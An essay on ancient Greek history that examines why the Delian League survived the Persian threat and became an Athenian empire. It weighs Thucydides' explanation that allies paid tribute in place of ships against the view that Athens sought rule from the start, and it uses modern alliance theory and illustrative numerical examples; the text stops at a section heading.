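# How the Delian League became an Athenian empire instead of dissolving

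## The alliance against Persia and why it was expected to end

The Delian League is the modern name for an alliance that Greek cities around the Aegean Sea formed under Athenian leadership in 478/7 BC to continue their war against the Persian Empire. (Historians write 478/7 because the Athenian year ran from summer to summer.) The name comes from the small island of Delos, where the League first kept its treasury. Persia never invaded Greece again, yet the League did not break up. Athens kept the members in it, by force where necessary, and collected a yearly payment in silver, called tribute, from nearly all of them. This ended only when Sparta and its allies defeated Athens in 404. Historians call the same group of cities the Athenian empire once Athens ruled them, but they disagree about when, or whether, the alliance became an empire.

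While the Athenian empire still stood, Greeks were already arguing about how it had grown out of the Delian League. Modern alliance theorists also have reason to find the change odd, since many of them expect an alliance to fall apart after it wins its war.

### The course of events

| Date (BC) | Events |
|---|---|
| 490 | A Persian force lands at Marathon, near Athens, and the Athenians defeat it. |
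| 480 | King Xerxes of Persia invades Greece. The Greeks who resist, under Spartan command, lose at Thermopylae and win at sea off Salamis. |
| 479 | The Greeks destroy the Persian army at Plataea and win again at Mycale, on the coast of Asia Minor. The Greek cities of that coast (Ionia) revolt from Persia. |
| 478 | A Greek fleet under the Spartan Pausanias takes most of Cyprus and then Byzantium. The allies turn against Pausanias, and Sparta gives up the war overseas. |
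| 478/7 | Athens and the allies found the Delian League. |
| 470s–460s | The League captures Eion and Scyros and forces the city of Carystus to join. Naxos tries to leave, and Athens brings it back by siege. |
| 466 at the latest | The League destroys a Persian fleet at the river Eurymedon in southern Asia Minor. |
| 465 | Thasos revolts and surrenders in the third year of a siege. |
| 462/1 | Athens ends its alliance with Sparta. |
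| c. 460–454 | Athens and its allies support an Egyptian revolt against Persia and lose most of the force they send. |
| 454 | The usual date for the removal of the League's treasury from Delos to Athens. |
| 446/5 | After revolts in Euboea and Megara, and a Spartan invasion of Athenian territory, Athens and Sparta agree on a truce of thirty years. |
| 440–439 | Samos revolts, and Athens needs about a year to subdue it. |
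| 431 | The Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta begins. |
| 428 | Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, revolts and fails. |
| 413–412 | Athens loses a great expedition against Syracuse in Sicily, and many allies revolt. |
| 404 | Athens surrenders, and the empire ends. |

The order of events between 478 and 454 is fairly secure, but historians have to work out the years by piecing together scraps from several writers, with a good deal of guesswork.

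Sparta's departure in 478 put Athens in charge. The fullest account is in *From the end of the Persian to the beginning of the Peloponnesian War*, a chapter of the history by Thucydides, an Athenian who lived through the later part of the story. According to Thucydides, Pausanias behaved more like a despot than a general, so the Ionians and the other newly freed Greeks went to the Athenians, "as their kinsmen", and asked them to take over. Sparta recalled Pausanias for trial and sent a replacement with a small force, but the allies would not accept him. After that Sparta sent nobody. It feared that service abroad would spoil other commanders as it had spoiled Pausanias, it wanted to be rid of the Persian war, and it thought the Athenians competent and friendly.

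Other ancient writers describe less goodwill between Sparta and Athens. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century work attributed to Aristotle, says Athens gained command at sea despite Spartan opposition, and credits the Athenian statesman Aristides with taking advantage of Pausanias's disgrace. Herodotus, the historian of the Persian Wars, also hints at Athenian manoeuvring. The two versions differ over how the Spartans felt, but they agree that the Ionian cities changed leaders of their own accord, and no writer claims that Athens compelled them.

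### How the League worked at first

Two slightly different versions of the founding terms survive. According to Thucydides, the professed aim was to ravage the Persian king's territory in revenge for what the Greeks had suffered. Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. It created a board of treasurers, the Hellenotamiai or "treasurers of the Greeks", to receive the payments, and set the first total at 460 talents of silver. The money was kept on Delos, where the members met in the temple to decide policy together.

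Aristotle says that Aristides made the first assessment of what each city owed, then exchanged oaths with the Ionians for an offensive and defensive alliance. The cities swore to have the same friends and enemies, and the parties then threw lumps of iron into the sea. Historians usually interpret this as a promise to keep the oath until the iron floated, meaning for ever.

Whether the alliance was meant to end depends on which account of its founding one stresses. If its purpose was to plunder the Persian king, it would naturally end once the members had taken their revenge or made peace. If the members swore to share friends and enemies until iron floats, the alliance was permanent, and a city that left would be breaking its oath however quiet the Persians had become. Both accounts may well be true, since one describes the purpose and the other the oath. In that case, each side in a later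 quarrel could appeal to what had been agreed at the founding.

The League also favored Athens from the start. All the members took part in its meetings, but the treasurers were Athenians, as was Cimon, the general who led the early campaigns. Whoever drew up the terms seems to have found this natural, since Athens had by far the largest fleet and the allies had asked it to lead.

Over time, the main cost of contributing a warship was its crew. The standard warship, the trireme, carried about 200 men, 170 of them rowers. At a drachma a day per man, the crew cost about 6,000 drachmas, or one talent, for a thirty-day month at sea. Historians debate the rate of pay, however. Moses Finley, in the opening essay of *The Athenian Empire* (2008), edited by Polly Low, gives a third or a half of a drachma a day early in the fifth century, rising to a full drachma by about 431. At the lower rates, a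 crew cost between a third and a half of a talent a month. The price of a hull is unknown (the common guess is one to two talents), but a trireme could last twenty years or more if it survived storms and battle.

In 428 Mytilene sent ten triremes to Athens, a small squadron for routine duty. Even at half a drachma a man per day, Finley estimates, the crews cost five talents a month. Two months of this service therefore cost Mytilene about as much as Lampsacus was then paying in tribute for a year, roughly ten talents. At the same rate, crews for a dozen triremes cost thirty talents over a five-month sailing season, roughly what Athens spent each year on building the Parthenon.

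Thucydides' figure of 460 talents is harder to trust. If it is right, it would have paid the crews of 92 triremes for a five-month season at a drachma a day, or of 184 at half a drachma, a large fleet either way. Finley rejects it, arguing that the organisers wanted ships and would not have started from a target in cash. He also points out that the later Athenian tribute records normally add up to less than 400 talents a year, although the League had grown by then. Scholars who defend the figure have tried including the value of the ships, which Thucydides does not do. It seems safest to treat 460 talents as what Thucydides believed and not to base any argument on it.

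### Where the evidence comes from

Most of this account rests on Thucydides. His subject was the war that began in 431 BC, and he covers the half-century before it in a digression, which he justifies by saying that earlier writers had skipped the period and that it explains how the empire grew. He leaves out the removal of the treasury and several revolts that are known from other evidence. Much of his sharpest analysis of Athenian power is in speeches, and scholars have long disputed how closely these match what the speakers said. The only other continuous account is by Diodorus, who wrote in the first century BC and relied heavily, and not very critically, on the fourth-century historian Ephorus. Plutarch's biographies, the comedies of Aristophanes and a hostile pamphlet on Athenian democracy by an anonymous author known as "the Old Oligarch" fill some of the gaps.

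The Athenians also cut decrees and accounts in stone. These inscriptions are the nearest thing to official papers, but many are broken or hard to date. Hardly any are older than the 450s, so the League's first twenty years have almost no documents. Low warns that Athenians produced nearly all the evidence, on stone or in books. Complaints from the allied cities survive mostly in words that Thucydides wrote for them.

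### Alliance, hegemony, empire

Neither "Delian League" nor "Athenian empire" is an ancient name, and Low points out that neither is neutral. "League" suggests that the promises of 478 meant something for a while, while "empire" suggests that Athens ran the alliance for its own benefit. Greek writers used several terms loosely and could call the same arrangement an alliance (*summachia*), a leadership (*hegemonia*), a rule (*arche*) or, when angry, a tyranny.

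The word "hegemony" comes from the Greek *hēgemonia*, which means leadership of allies in war and foreign policy that leaves them to govern themselves. Thucydides describes the early League this way. In C. F. Smith's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919), the Athenians exercised "at first a leadership over allies who were autonomous" and who took part in common assemblies. In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle distinguishes hegemony from empire by what the leading state controls. A hegemon controls other states' foreign policy, while an imperial power controls their domestic politics as well.

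Finley rejected this. He thought an empire exists wherever one state exercises authority, power or control over others for an extended time, and that "hegemony" was merely a softer word for it. When Athens attacked Melos in 416, after the island refused to join, he remarked that it would have been little comfort to the Melians to learn that the measure was hegemonial and not imperial. Instead of a definition, he listed things a dominant state may do to others for its own benefit, all of which Athens eventually did to some extent. It may limit their freedom in foreign affairs, interfere in their politics and courts, make them serve in its wars, take tribute, confiscate land, with or without sending settlers, and exploit their economies in other ways.

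The date when the League became an empire depends on how empire is defined. Naxos tried to leave in the 470s or 460s, and Athens forced it back. Finley already counts this as empire, and he thinks looking for the year in which the League became one is a waste of effort. By Doyle's definition, the answer depends on whether Athens also told the Naxians how to run their city, which nobody knows. Historians who do look for a turning point have put it in 478 itself, in the 460s and 450s, or as late as the Peloponnesian War.

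For explaining why the League did not end, the label matters less than the distinction between three outcomes. An alliance can dissolve, with its members going their own ways and nobody forcing any of them to stay. It can become subordination, in which the strongest member keeps the alliance together by ruling the rest. Between these, the allies can stay together because they still want to, a possibility to which theorists have paid too little attention.

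### Why theorists expect victors to fall out

The political scientist James Davis collects the standard arguments for why alliances end after victory in *Victims of Success*, a study written for NATO. The best known is from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no authority above them to protect them from one another, and none can be sure what another intends. Each therefore watches what the others are able to do, and when it has to pick a side, it picks the weaker one, because the stronger one threatens it. Once the common enemy is gone, the strongest of the victors is the strongest state left, and its partners have good reason to line up against it. Dividing the spoils makes this worse. If two allies split the gains two to one, both are richer than before, but the one with the larger share can use it to harm the other, so a nervous ally may prefer no division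 at all.

William Riker reached the same conclusion in 1962 from the theory of coalitions. When one side can gain only what the other side loses, a coalition needs opponents to gain from. After a total victory the coalition includes everyone, so it has no one left to win from and its members start to quarrel. Riker thought this had happened after the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. In 1987 Stephen Walt added the examples of Austria and Prussia after their joint war on Denmark in 1864, and China and Vietnam after the United States withdrew from Vietnam.

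Ten years later, Walt's *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997) gave a fuller account of why alliances break up. Membership limits a state's freedom of action, so states will drop an alliance that no longer serves a purpose. This can happen when the enemy grows weaker or seems less hostile, when members find other ways to protect themselves, or when they stop trusting one another's promises. Domestic politics can also end an alliance. Two of Walt's points apply directly to the Delian League. Alliances become fragile when one member grows much stronger, because it needs the others less and they begin to fear it. Alliances for attack are also generally more fragile than alliances for defence, since nothing holds them together once they have beaten their victim. Prussia's alliance with Italy in 1866 lasted a few weeks, and the Balkan states that beat Turkey in 1913 were fighting each other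 within days. The League, an association of cities for ravaging the Persian king's land with one member far stronger than the rest, looks fragile on both counts.

Walt also asked why some alliances last, and named strong leaders who act to discourage defection, a high degree of institutionalisation and a sense of shared identity. The League had a treasury, a board of treasurers, regular assessments and a common assembly, which was a lot of organisation for a Greek alliance. The Ionians had appealed to the Athenians as kin, and Athens discouraged defection by besieging members that tried to leave. But Walt's example was NATO, whose members were mostly free to leave. His list helps to explain why the League survived, but is much less useful for explaining why some members had to pull down their walls and hand over their ships.

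Davis doubted that there was much of a pattern to explain. He examined five victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and asked whether the victors in each had fallen out and, if so, whether they had done so because they feared one another's power. Under the criteria he took from the theorists, a case counted if the former allies balanced against one another or if they failed to agree on the spoils because each worried about the other's share.

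The allies that beat Napoleon had serious disputes but grew closer. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain renewed their alliance in 1815, admitted defeated France in 1818, and kept up some form of cooperation until the Crimean War. Britain, France and Austria, the allies against Russia in that war, signed a new treaty in April 1856 to guarantee the peace. After 1918 Britain and France quarrelled bitterly over how much Germany should pay, but Britain did not intervene when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and both countries signed the Locarno agreements in 1925. Austria and Prussia went to war in 1866, two years after beating Denmark together, but Davis blames their rivalry over who would unite Germany and notes that they had managed to divide the Danish spoils. Only the alliance of 1945 fits the theory, and only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union turned against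 each other, but Davis thinks Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in Eastern Europe did more to cause this than the balance of forces. Britain then sided with the stronger of the two, whereas Waltz would have expected it to join the weaker.

Five cases are few, and Davis concedes that he left out smaller powers and everything before Napoleon. His treatment of 1866 is also debatable, since most people would say two allies had fallen out if they fought each other within two years of winning, whatever the motive. Counting only outcomes, two of the five coalitions ended badly, which is still far from a rule. The cases do show that the League's survival was not an anomaly in itself, because other coalitions have outlived their wars by agreement. But unlike Naxos, the members of Davis's coalitions were great powers, each with its own army and other states to turn to.

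### The part of the alliance that did break up

The wider Greek alliance that fought Xerxes under Spartan command is a closer comparison. The League grew out of that alliance, and Athens remained a member of it after 478. The wider alliance broke up after the Persian threat receded, much as Waltz would have expected.

Mistrust between Sparta and Athens began right after the victories of 479, when, according to Thucydides, the Spartans sent envoys to ask the Athenians not to rebuild their city walls. The envoys argued that the Persians could use a walled city as a base if they invaded a third time, but Sparta was mainly responding to pressure from its allies, who were alarmed by the new Athenian navy. The Athenian leader Themistocles went to Sparta and stalled, claiming to be waiting for his colleagues, while men, women and children in Athens built the wall from whatever stone they could find,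 including tombstones. He then told the Spartans that the wall was built. They hid their annoyance, and the alliance lasted about seventeen more years.

The alliance between Athens and Sparta against Persia ended after Sparta sent away Athenian troops who had come to help it. An earthquake struck Sparta in the 460s, and the helots, the subject population who worked the Spartans' land, revolted and held out on Mount Ithome. Sparta called on its allies, especially the Athenians, who were known for their skill in sieges, and Cimon brought a considerable force. When the assault failed, the Spartans began to worry about "the enterprising and revolutionary character of the Athenians", and about what they might do if the rebels won them over. They sent home the Athenians, alone of all the allies, saying only that they no longer needed them. The Athenians were insulted, and as soon as they returned,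 in 462/1, they broke off the alliance against Persia and made a new one with Argos, Sparta's old enemy. Within a few years Athens and Sparta fought each other at Tanagra in central Greece.

Waltz's reasoning explains much of the break between Athens and Sparta. The Persians had lost their fleet at the Eurymedon at least a few years earlier, the two strongest victors were now each other's main worry, and Athens sought a partner on the other side of Sparta. But Davis's complaint about such cases also applies, since the theory doesn't explain why the break took as long as seventeen years. The Spartans at Ithome also feared Athenian politics, and Davis found that former allies fall out over politics more often than over naval strength. In 479 the worry had been only about ships. Thucydides gives both motives, at different dates, and there is no good reason to choose between them.

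After the victory over Persia, the alliance between Sparta and Athens ended, but the Delian League continued. Sparta and Athens could part because neither was able to hold the other. Sparta had the better army and its own league in the Peloponnese, while Athens had the fleet and new walls. Most cities in the Delian League had no comparable strength. This may not be the only reason for the different outcomes, since the two groups also differed in geography and in how much they had to fear from Persia. But the case of Aegina, which passed from the first group to the second, suggests that strength mattered. This island naval power had fought beside Athens at Salamis and stayed outside the League. A few years after the break with Sparta, the Athenians beat Aegina's fleet, took seventy ships and besieged the city. Troops from the Peloponnese came to help but could not save it. Aegina pulled down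 its walls, gave up its ships and agreed to pay tribute.

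## Thucydides' explanation: allies who paid instead of serving

Thucydides thought Athens could rule the other members of the Delian League because most of them had given up their ships willingly, rather than losing them in battle as Aegina did. The allies grew tired of campaigning and arranged to send silver instead of ships, and Athens spent the silver on its own navy. When an ally later tried to leave, it had no fleet and no recent experience of war, so Athens could force it back.

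Just after reporting the siege of Naxos, Thucydides writes that most revolts came from allies who had fallen behind with their tribute or ships, or had failed to serve. The Athenians insisted on everything a city owed and put pressure on people who were not used to long campaigns and did not want them. They had also become less agreeable leaders. In Richard Crawley's translation, the Athenians did more than their fair share of the service, while in C. F. Smith's they refused to campaign "on terms of equality" with the allies. Either way, the partnership had become unequal, which made it easy for Athens to subdue anyone who left.

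Most allies escaped the pressure by arranging to stay at home and pay Athens the cost of the ships they would have sent. Historians call this change commutation. Thucydides says the allies had themselves to blame.

This explanation is strong because it doesn't require Athens to have wanted an empire in 478 (although Thucydides' word for the League's professed aim can also mean "pretext"). It requires only that each ally preferred paying to rowing and that Athens took the money. It also explains why the League didn't break up after its victory, as some theorists expect alliances to do. A city that has lost interest in a war will normally want to leave the alliance fighting it, but League members could stop fighting by paying instead. If a city later wanted to leave the League as well, it no longer had the forces to resist Athens.

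Some five centuries later, the biographer Plutarch told much the same story as Thucydides in *Life of Cimon, 11*, but credited the policy to the Athenian general Cimon. In his account, the Persians had gone and the allies wanted to farm. Other Athenian generals prosecuted cities that sent no men or ships, and made Athens hated. Cimon used no compulsion. He accepted money, or ships without crews, and let the allies settle into comfort while he put one Athenian crew after another through hard service, paid with the allies' own silver. In this way, Plutarch says, he made the Athenians "lords of their own paymasters". But in his life of Pericles, Plutarch credited the naval training programme to Pericles. This is one reason why the naval historian Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, doubts that Cimon mattered so much. (The Pentecontaetia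 is the period of about fifty years between the Persian and Peloponnesian Wars.) Blackman does believe the detail about ships without crews, which Plutarch could not have worked out from Thucydides.

Blackman guesses that the allies at first owed at most 200 ships and Athens perhaps 150. If he is roughly right, the allies together could have outnumbered Athens. After 450 only Lesbos, Chios and Samos still sent ships regularly. He dates most of the important changes from ships to money after the battle of the Eurymedon, when the allies had less to fear from Persia and less hope of covering their costs with booty. He also adds a cause that neither ancient writer mentions. Most allied triremes dated from around 480 and were wearing out by the 460s and 450s, so many cities had to choose between replacing most of a fleet at once and paying a predictable sum every year.

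### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that Athens has 100 warships and that ten allies have 10 each. Building, maintaining and crewing a ship costs one unit of silver a year. When an ally pays instead of serving, it stops keeping its 10 ships and sends Athens 10 units, which Athens uses to keep 10 more ships of its own.

| Allies that have commuted | Athenian ships | Allied ships | Athenian ships per allied ship |
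|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 130 | 70 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 140 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 160 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 170 | 30 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 180 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 190 | 10 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | – |

The League has 200 ships and spends 200 units in every row of the table, so it looks equally strong to Persia throughout. Within the League, however, power shifts to Athens as allies pay instead of serving. Each ally gives up very little by switching to payment, because its ten ships could never have beaten Athens' hundred. But together the allies lose the joint fleet that could have matched Athens, and no single city feels responsible for that loss.

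Suppose all ten allies refuse their contributions in the same year. If they have all been supplying ships, they have 100 against Athens' 100. If they have all been paying money instead, Athens has 200 ships and can still pay for 100 from its own revenue, or more if it has saved some of the tribute. The allies then have to build ships and train rowers while the Athenian navy is offshore.

The example overstates Athens' gain, because tribute often cost a maritime city less than ships did, as Finley's figures for Mytilene and Lampsacus suggest. If each ally pays 6 units instead of 10, the League's fleet shrinks from 200 to 160 once all ten have switched to tribute, but every ship in it is Athenian. The alliance is then weaker against Persia, though Athens is much stronger against its allies. Finley thinks Athens accepted this kind of loss to have a navy entirely its own, and could afford it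 because of its income from the empire.

Nobody knows how much of the early tribute went into ships. *The Athenian Tribute Lists* argues that nearly all of it went into the reserve at first, and that Athens maintained the size of the fleet with the extra money from cities that had switched from supplying ships to paying. The uncertainty matters less because Athens could use saved silver to pay crews in an emergency.

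### Naxos and Thasos

The island of Naxos was the first ally that tried to leave, around 470. Thucydides says in one sentence that Naxos left, Athens made war on it, and it came back after a siege. He does not say why the Naxians left, how long they held out or what terms they got. "Revolt" may be too strong a word. Henry Dale, who translated Thucydides in the 1850s, noted that at this early date the Greek verb means something closer to standing aloof, so perhaps the Naxians just stopped turning up. Thucydides calls Naxos the first allied city that Athens "enslaved" contrary to established usage. Finley points out that this is a metaphor Thucydides liked to use for Athenian interference in a city's independence. The Athenians had literally enslaved people at Eion and Scyros.

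Naxos does not fit Thucydides' explanation well. It had probably been sending ships rather than money, since four to six Naxian triremes had defected to the Greeks before Salamis. Blackman thinks Naxos never had more than about fifteen, and a fleet that small had no chance against Athens', even with practised crews. Historians have usually assumed that Athens confiscated the Naxian ships after the revolt, but Thucydides doesn't mention it, and Blackman suspects that Athens may have started confiscating allies' ships only after the next revolt.

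Thasos, a rich island in the northern Aegean, revolted in 465. In Crawley's translation of *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides traces the revolt to a quarrel over trading posts on the Thracian coast opposite the island and a mine there that the Thasians owned. He doesn't mention arrears or missing ships. At about the same time, Athens sent ten thousand settlers, both Athenians and allies, to a place called Nine Ways in the same part of the mainland. They took it, but when they pushed inland the Thracians cut them off at Drabescus.

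The Thasians fought the Athenians at sea and lost. According to Plutarch (*Life of Cimon* 14), Cimon captured 33 of their ships. The Athenians then landed and besieged the city, and the Thasians asked Sparta to help them by invading Athenian territory. The Spartans secretly promised to do so, and Thucydides says they meant to, but the earthquake and the helot revolt stopped them. Thasos surrendered in the third year of the siege. The Thasians had to pull down their walls, hand over their ships, pay a sum of money at once and tribute in future, and give up the mine and their other possessions on the mainland.

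Sparta's promise to help Thasos by invading Attica is hard to evaluate. The Spartans gave it in secret and never carried it out, and Thucydides, writing decades later, does not say how he heard of it. If he is right, Sparta was ready to attack Athens several years before their open quarrel at Ithome, and the Athenians who marched there to help were helping a city that had just agreed to invade their land. By preventing the invasion, an earthquake would also have done much to decide whether Thasos could leave the League, because an Athenian fleet occupied at Thasos could not have defended the farms of Attica.

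Thucydides writes of the allies that a revolt "always found them without resources or experience for war". This cannot be true of Thasos. Blackman puts its fleet at fifty or sixty ships. It had plenty of timber and its own mines, and it had begun building warships out of public revenue at least ten years before Athens did, but it still lost. If Blackman is right that most cities switched from providing ships to paying money after the Eurymedon, few can have done so by 465, when Thasos revolted, so other allies' silver had not yet added much to the Athenian fleet. The Athenians owed their advantage mainly to the fleet they had started with and to the Phoenician ships they had captured at the Eurymedon, which may have numbered more than a hundred.

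The switch from sending ships to paying money explains the later revolts much better. In Blackman's reconstruction, the cities of the large island of Euboea had stopped sending ships by about 450. When they revolted in 446, Pericles had to break off to face a Spartan invasion, but he then returned and subdued the whole island, apparently in one campaign. Samos, which had kept its fleet, held Athens off for most of a year. The terms that Athens gave Thasos amount to a forced version of the same switch, since they left Thasos with no ships and a yearly payment, like a city that had asked to pay instead of serve.

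### Tired of war, or tired of Athens?

Finley accepts that the allies began paying instead of serving, but not that they did so because they disliked serving abroad. He argues that these cities had never built and manned warships just for defense, and that they had served abroad willingly enough in the past. Blackman's evidence supports this. Greeks from Ionia and the neighboring coasts had provided the core of the Persian king Darius' fleet for his campaign against the Scythians, and Ionian allies stayed with the Athenians through the winter of 479/8 to besiege Sestos. Finley thinks the allies' attitude changed because they were now serving "an alien, imperial state" on its terms. At first they refused to send what they owed, but after seeing what happened to cities that refused, they gave up their ships instead.

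On this view Thucydides reverses cause and effect. The allies began paying money instead of supplying ships because they were already subjects, and there was little point in keeping an expensive fleet if Athens decided where it went.

Several of Blackman's causes, such as ageing ships and the loss of booty once the enemy stayed away, don't depend on how Athens behaved. But these were as much reasons to leave the alliance as to pay it. A city that no longer wanted to campaign and was free to leave could have avoided the expense of both ships and tribute. After Naxos the allies knew they were not free to leave, so they could choose only between serving and paying. This seems to me the decisive point in Finley's favour, at least for every city that commuted after Naxos, and Thucydides' own remarks about Athenian severity support it. The rest of the explanation still holds, because the cities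 that commuted lost the means to resist, whatever their reasons for commuting.

Finley's view also addresses a puzzle that Blackman noticed. Thucydides promises to explain why allies revolted, but he explains only why they switched from serving to paying and why their revolts failed. If paying was the lighter burden, it is unclear why cities that had arranged to pay went on to revolt. Blackman supposes that some of them found the money harder to raise than they had hoped and fell into arrears. That may be so, but if their complaint was about being under Athens, paying would not have resolved it.

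Thucydides' omissions make all this harder to check. Low asks why he recorded the beginning of tribute but not the move of the League's treasury to Athens. Perhaps he was interested in ships and cared little where the silver was kept. The omission matters little if, as Finley thinks, the move was a symbol of Athenian control and changed nothing by itself. Plutarch reports that the Samians, who were allies, proposed it. Thucydides' silence about some of the revolts is a more serious problem. Erythrae and Miletus, on the coast of Asia Minor, seem to have revolted in the 450s, and Blackman thinks that both may still have been contributing ships until then, perhaps eight or ten each. Cases like these could show whether cities lost because they had switched from providing ships to paying or because they were small, but there are too few of them to tell.

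### Why the Athenians thought they could not let go

The allies were weak, but Athens could still have let them go. In two speeches, Thucydides gives the Athenians' reasons for keeping them.

In 432, when Sparta's allies were pressing it to declare war, some Athenian envoys who were in Sparta on other business asked to speak. Thucydides reports them as saying that Athens had not taken its empire by force, since the allies had asked it to lead. They said that fear had then driven the Athenians to extend their power, and that honour and interest had become motives later. By the time almost everyone hated them, some revolts had been put down and Sparta was no longer a friend, it no longer seemed safe to give up the empire, "especially as all who left us would fall to you". The envoys told the Spartans that any other leader would have done the same, and that Sparta's allies would have come to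 hate it too if it had stayed in command.

The envoys also explained why the allies hated Athens. They said Athens settled disputes with its allies in court, where a stronger power might have used force, so the allies thought of themselves as equals and resented losing a lawsuit more than they would have resented violence. They added that the allies had put up with far worse from the Persians.

Pericles gave the second speech in 430, when the Athenians had lost their farms to Spartan raids and were suffering from a plague, and many wanted peace. He warned them that they risked losing their empire and would then be in danger from the people they had ruled. He compared the empire to a tyranny and said, in Crawley's translation of Thucydides, that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe".

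A leader whose allies still like it loses only an ally's contribution by letting that ally go. But a ruler that has besieged cities and taken their land and ships has to expect a freed city to want revenge, and to have money for it, since it no longer pays tribute. If there is a rival nearby, the city can join it, so the ruler loses the city's strength and the rival gains it. Suppose Athens has a strength of 200 and Sparta 150 (these numbers are also invented), and three allies worth 10 each go free. Athens still leads by 170 to 150 if they stay neutral, but trails by 170 to 180 if they join Sparta. The three might promise to stay neutral, but a weakened Athens could not hold them to it. So Athens keeps its allies by force, which makes more enemies, and letting go becomes more dangerous every year.

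It is a good argument for ruling, but both speakers had an interest in making it, since the envoys wanted to talk Sparta out of a war and Pericles wanted the Athenians to keep fighting. Pericles also left out the choices short of giving up the whole empire at once, such as cutting the tribute or giving some allies back their independence.

The speakers may not have said these things. Thucydides says he wrote speeches roughly as he thought the speakers would have put what they had to say, while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they did say. These two aims are in tension. Older historians tended to treat the speeches as accurate reports in Thucydides' style. Low writes that more recent historians are more inclined to read them as his own analysis. She asks whether an Athenian assembly would have been happy to hear its empire called a tyranny, as both Pericles and the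 later politician Cleon call it in Thucydides. The envoys' speech is also open to doubt, since it would have been odd to tell the Spartans, on the eve of a war, that every ally Athens lost would come over to them.

Thucydides wrote the speeches himself, which makes them weak evidence that Athenians really thought this way but doesn't make the argument any better or worse. His narrative of 447–446 supports the argument. Athens had controlled Boeotia, the region to its north, for about ten years when a force of Boeotian exiles and their friends defeated an Athenian army at Coronea. Athens gave up the whole region to get its prisoners back. Soon afterwards Euboea revolted. Then Megara revolted, let in troops from Corinth and other cities on Sparta's side, and killed most of the Athenian garrison, and a Spartan army marched into Attica. In the war that began in 431, both the Boeotians and the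 Megarians fought on Sparta's side. Athens gave up Boeotia after a defeat, not from a position of strength, and the defeat may have encouraged the others more than the release did. Still, events went much as the envoys and Pericles said they would.

The same reasoning does not explain the siege of Naxos. Around 470 Sparta was still on good terms with Athens and had given up the war overseas, so Naxos had no obvious rival to join if it left the League. Athens had not yet besieged any other ally that tried to leave. By Pericles' reasoning, Athens would have risked about as little by letting Naxos go then as it ever would, so the Athenians must have had some other reason for the siege.

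## The view that Athens sought rule from the start

The siege of Naxos is easier to explain if the Athenians had meant to rule their allies all along. On this view, the League never changed from an alliance into an empire, because the war against Persia gave Athens a reason to collect ships and money from other Greeks, and Athens used both for its own ends from the first campaigns.

Some historians who hold this view make a claim about what the Athenians wanted in 478. Finley thought nobody could know that, but that what the Athenians did in the next few years was enough to settle the question.

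### The word for the League's aim

The case that Athens sought rule from the start rests largely on one Greek word. Thucydides writes that the League's *proschēma* was to take revenge by ravaging the Persian king's land. The word literally means something held in front, like a screen. Hunter Rawlings (1977), in *Thucydides on the Purpose of the Delian League*, examined the other places where Herodotus and Thucydides use it. With one exception, it describes a false claim that covers a real motive. In Herodotus, for example, the Persian king's *proschēma* is that he is marching against Athens, but he intends to conquer all of Greece. Historians who translate Thucydides' sentence as "the purpose of the League was" have therefore turned a sceptical remark into a statement of fact.

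In those other passages the writer also states the real motive, but Thucydides doesn't do so here. Rawlings thinks he supplies it through the events he goes on to describe. Thucydides names the ravaging of Persian land as the aim but never mentions the League doing any. His verb for ravaging occurs once in his account of the fifty years, with Spartans as its subject. He gives one sentence to the great victory at the Eurymedon and a long paragraph to the revolt of Thasos, while Plutarch gives the Eurymedon two chapters and Thasos a sentence. Much later in the history, the Syracusan leader Hermocrates says in a speech against Athens that the Athenians took command supposedly to punish the Persians and then subdued their allies on one charge after another.

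Rawlings is probably right that Thucydides thought the official aim was not the whole truth. It is harder to show that Athens planned to rule from the start. Thucydides uses the word only three times, and the League passage lacks the explicit contrast that makes the other two clear, so he may mean it more mildly there. He also wrote decades later, when the outcome was known, and he was explaining the growth of Athenian power, which is enough to account for his passing over plundering raids. Herodotus gives some independent support, since he too thought the Athenians had used Pausanias's conduct as a pretext for taking command. But both writers were judging other people's motives. Rawlings claims only to show what Thucydides thought, and he accepts that Athenian control grew gradually.

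### Eion, Scyros and Carystus

The League's first campaigns are better evidence than the word. Thucydides names three before the siege of Naxos, and only one was against Persians.

Eion, at the mouth of the river Strymon in Thrace, still had a Persian garrison. The Athenians under Cimon took it by siege and sold the inhabitants as slaves. The allies had joined the League to fight Persia, but Athens also had something to gain at Eion. Kallet (2013), in *The Origins of the Athenian Economic ARCHE*, argues that the Athenians used the League's ships and money from the start, beginning with Eion, to gain land and profits for themselves, above all in Thrace. The later quarrel with Thasos over its mine and trading posts, and the attempt to settle Nine Ways, a few miles up the Strymon, fit her argument well.

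Scyros had nothing to do with Persia. The Athenians sold its inhabitants, the Dolopians, into slavery and settled the island themselves. Plutarch says the Dolopians were pirates, in which case every trading city in the Aegean was better off without them, but only Athenians got the land.

Carystus, a Greek city at the southern end of Euboea, is the most revealing of the three. It had not joined the League, and Athens fought it until it agreed to terms and became a member. Herodotus reports that Carystus surrendered to the Persians after a siege in 490 and sided with Xerxes in 480, so the Athenians could cite a grievance. The other members may also have resented a city that was protected by a fleet it did not pay for. But the Persians had left Greece by then, and Carystus on its own threatened nobody. Finley remarks that the League's voluntary principle had lasted only a very short time.

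Thucydides' list of campaigns is not a fair sample, so the fact that only one in three was against Persia is weak evidence that Athens sought rule from the start. If Rawlings is right, Thucydides deliberately left out fighting against Persia. Plutarch tells a story in which Cimon, after the capture of Sestos and Byzantium, raised enough from the ransom of Persian prisoners to keep the fleet going for several months. The League evidently fought the Persians more than Thucydides reports. His list still shows that within a few years Athens was willing to use the League's forces against Greeks who had not asked to join.

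### An instrument of compulsion

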